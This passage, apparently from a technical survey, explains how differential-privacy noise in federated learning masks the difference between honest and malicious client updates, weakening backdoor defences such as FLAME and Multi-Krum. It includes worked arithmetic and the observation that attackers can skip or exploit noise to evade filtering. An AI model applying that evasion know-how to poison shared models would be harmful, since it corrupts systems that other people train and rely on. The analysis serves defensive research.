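Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, so large networks produce large values of $r$. Suppose a client trains the MNIST network with 536,000 weights on a batch of 64 examples. The client limits each example's gradient to length 1, adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every entry of the sum, and divides by 64. The noise is 11.4 times as long as the longest possible average gradient.

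Suppose ten updates have length 1 before this noise. Nine are good, with a cosine of 0.36 between any two, and the bad one has a cosine of 0.27 with each of them. The server compares each update with the average of the other nine (own arithmetic):

| | Good client's score | Bad client's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before noise | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| After noise | 0.0079 | 0.0061 | 0.0018 |

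After noise is added, scores vary by about 0.0014 by chance. A cut-off halfway between the two scores would misclassify about a quarter of each kind of client. A fully reversed update would still differ from the good ones by about ten times the chance variation, so this amount of noise hides moderate differences better than large ones. In AFA, the scores of ten clients would settle near 0.32, as they do late in training, instead of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of client would shrink there too.

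Theory supports this, since many robust methods guarantee a result only if the updates' spread is small enough relative to the length of the true gradient. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) shows that privacy noise increases the spread, which makes this condition harder to meet. *Bridging Differential Privacy and Byzantine-Robustness via Model Aggregation* (2022) describes the same conflict and proposes that clients send randomly altered signs instead of noisy values.

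Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, measured how privacy noise affects six backdoor defences, including FLAME and Multi-Krum. They used MNIST with evenly distributed data, and 20% of the clients in each round were malicious. When every client added noise, the defences removed honest and malicious updates at almost the same rates. The noise itself weakened the backdoor, and the defences weakened it only slightly more. In another of their MNIST tests, FLAME partly separated the two kinds of update, keeping 37% of malicious updates and 59% of honest ones.

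Some defences, including FLAME, identified malicious clients more easily when those clients skipped the noise. Multi-Krum preferentially kept such clients because it relies on distance. The squared distance between two noisy updates is about $2r^2$, but only about $r^2$ between a noisy update and one without noise, so the attacker appears to have the closest neighbours (own derivation). Li and colleagues also found that attackers can deliberately exploit privacy noise as cover, and that the countermeasures tested reduced accuracy or privacy.

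A server that sees the original updates can filter them first and then add noise to the average, as FLAME does. This avoids the overlap, but clients have to trust the server with their individual updates.

### Use in deployed systems

There is no reliable evidence that deployed federated systems use similarity filters. None of the studies cited here reports such use, although companies may use these filters without publishing the details. ABBR was proposed partly because earlier privacy-preserving filters fell short of practical use, and its tests used public image datasets. Bhaskar and colleagues propose a loss-based method that avoids comparing updates, but they leave combining it with secure aggregation and testing it in large real-world systems to future work.
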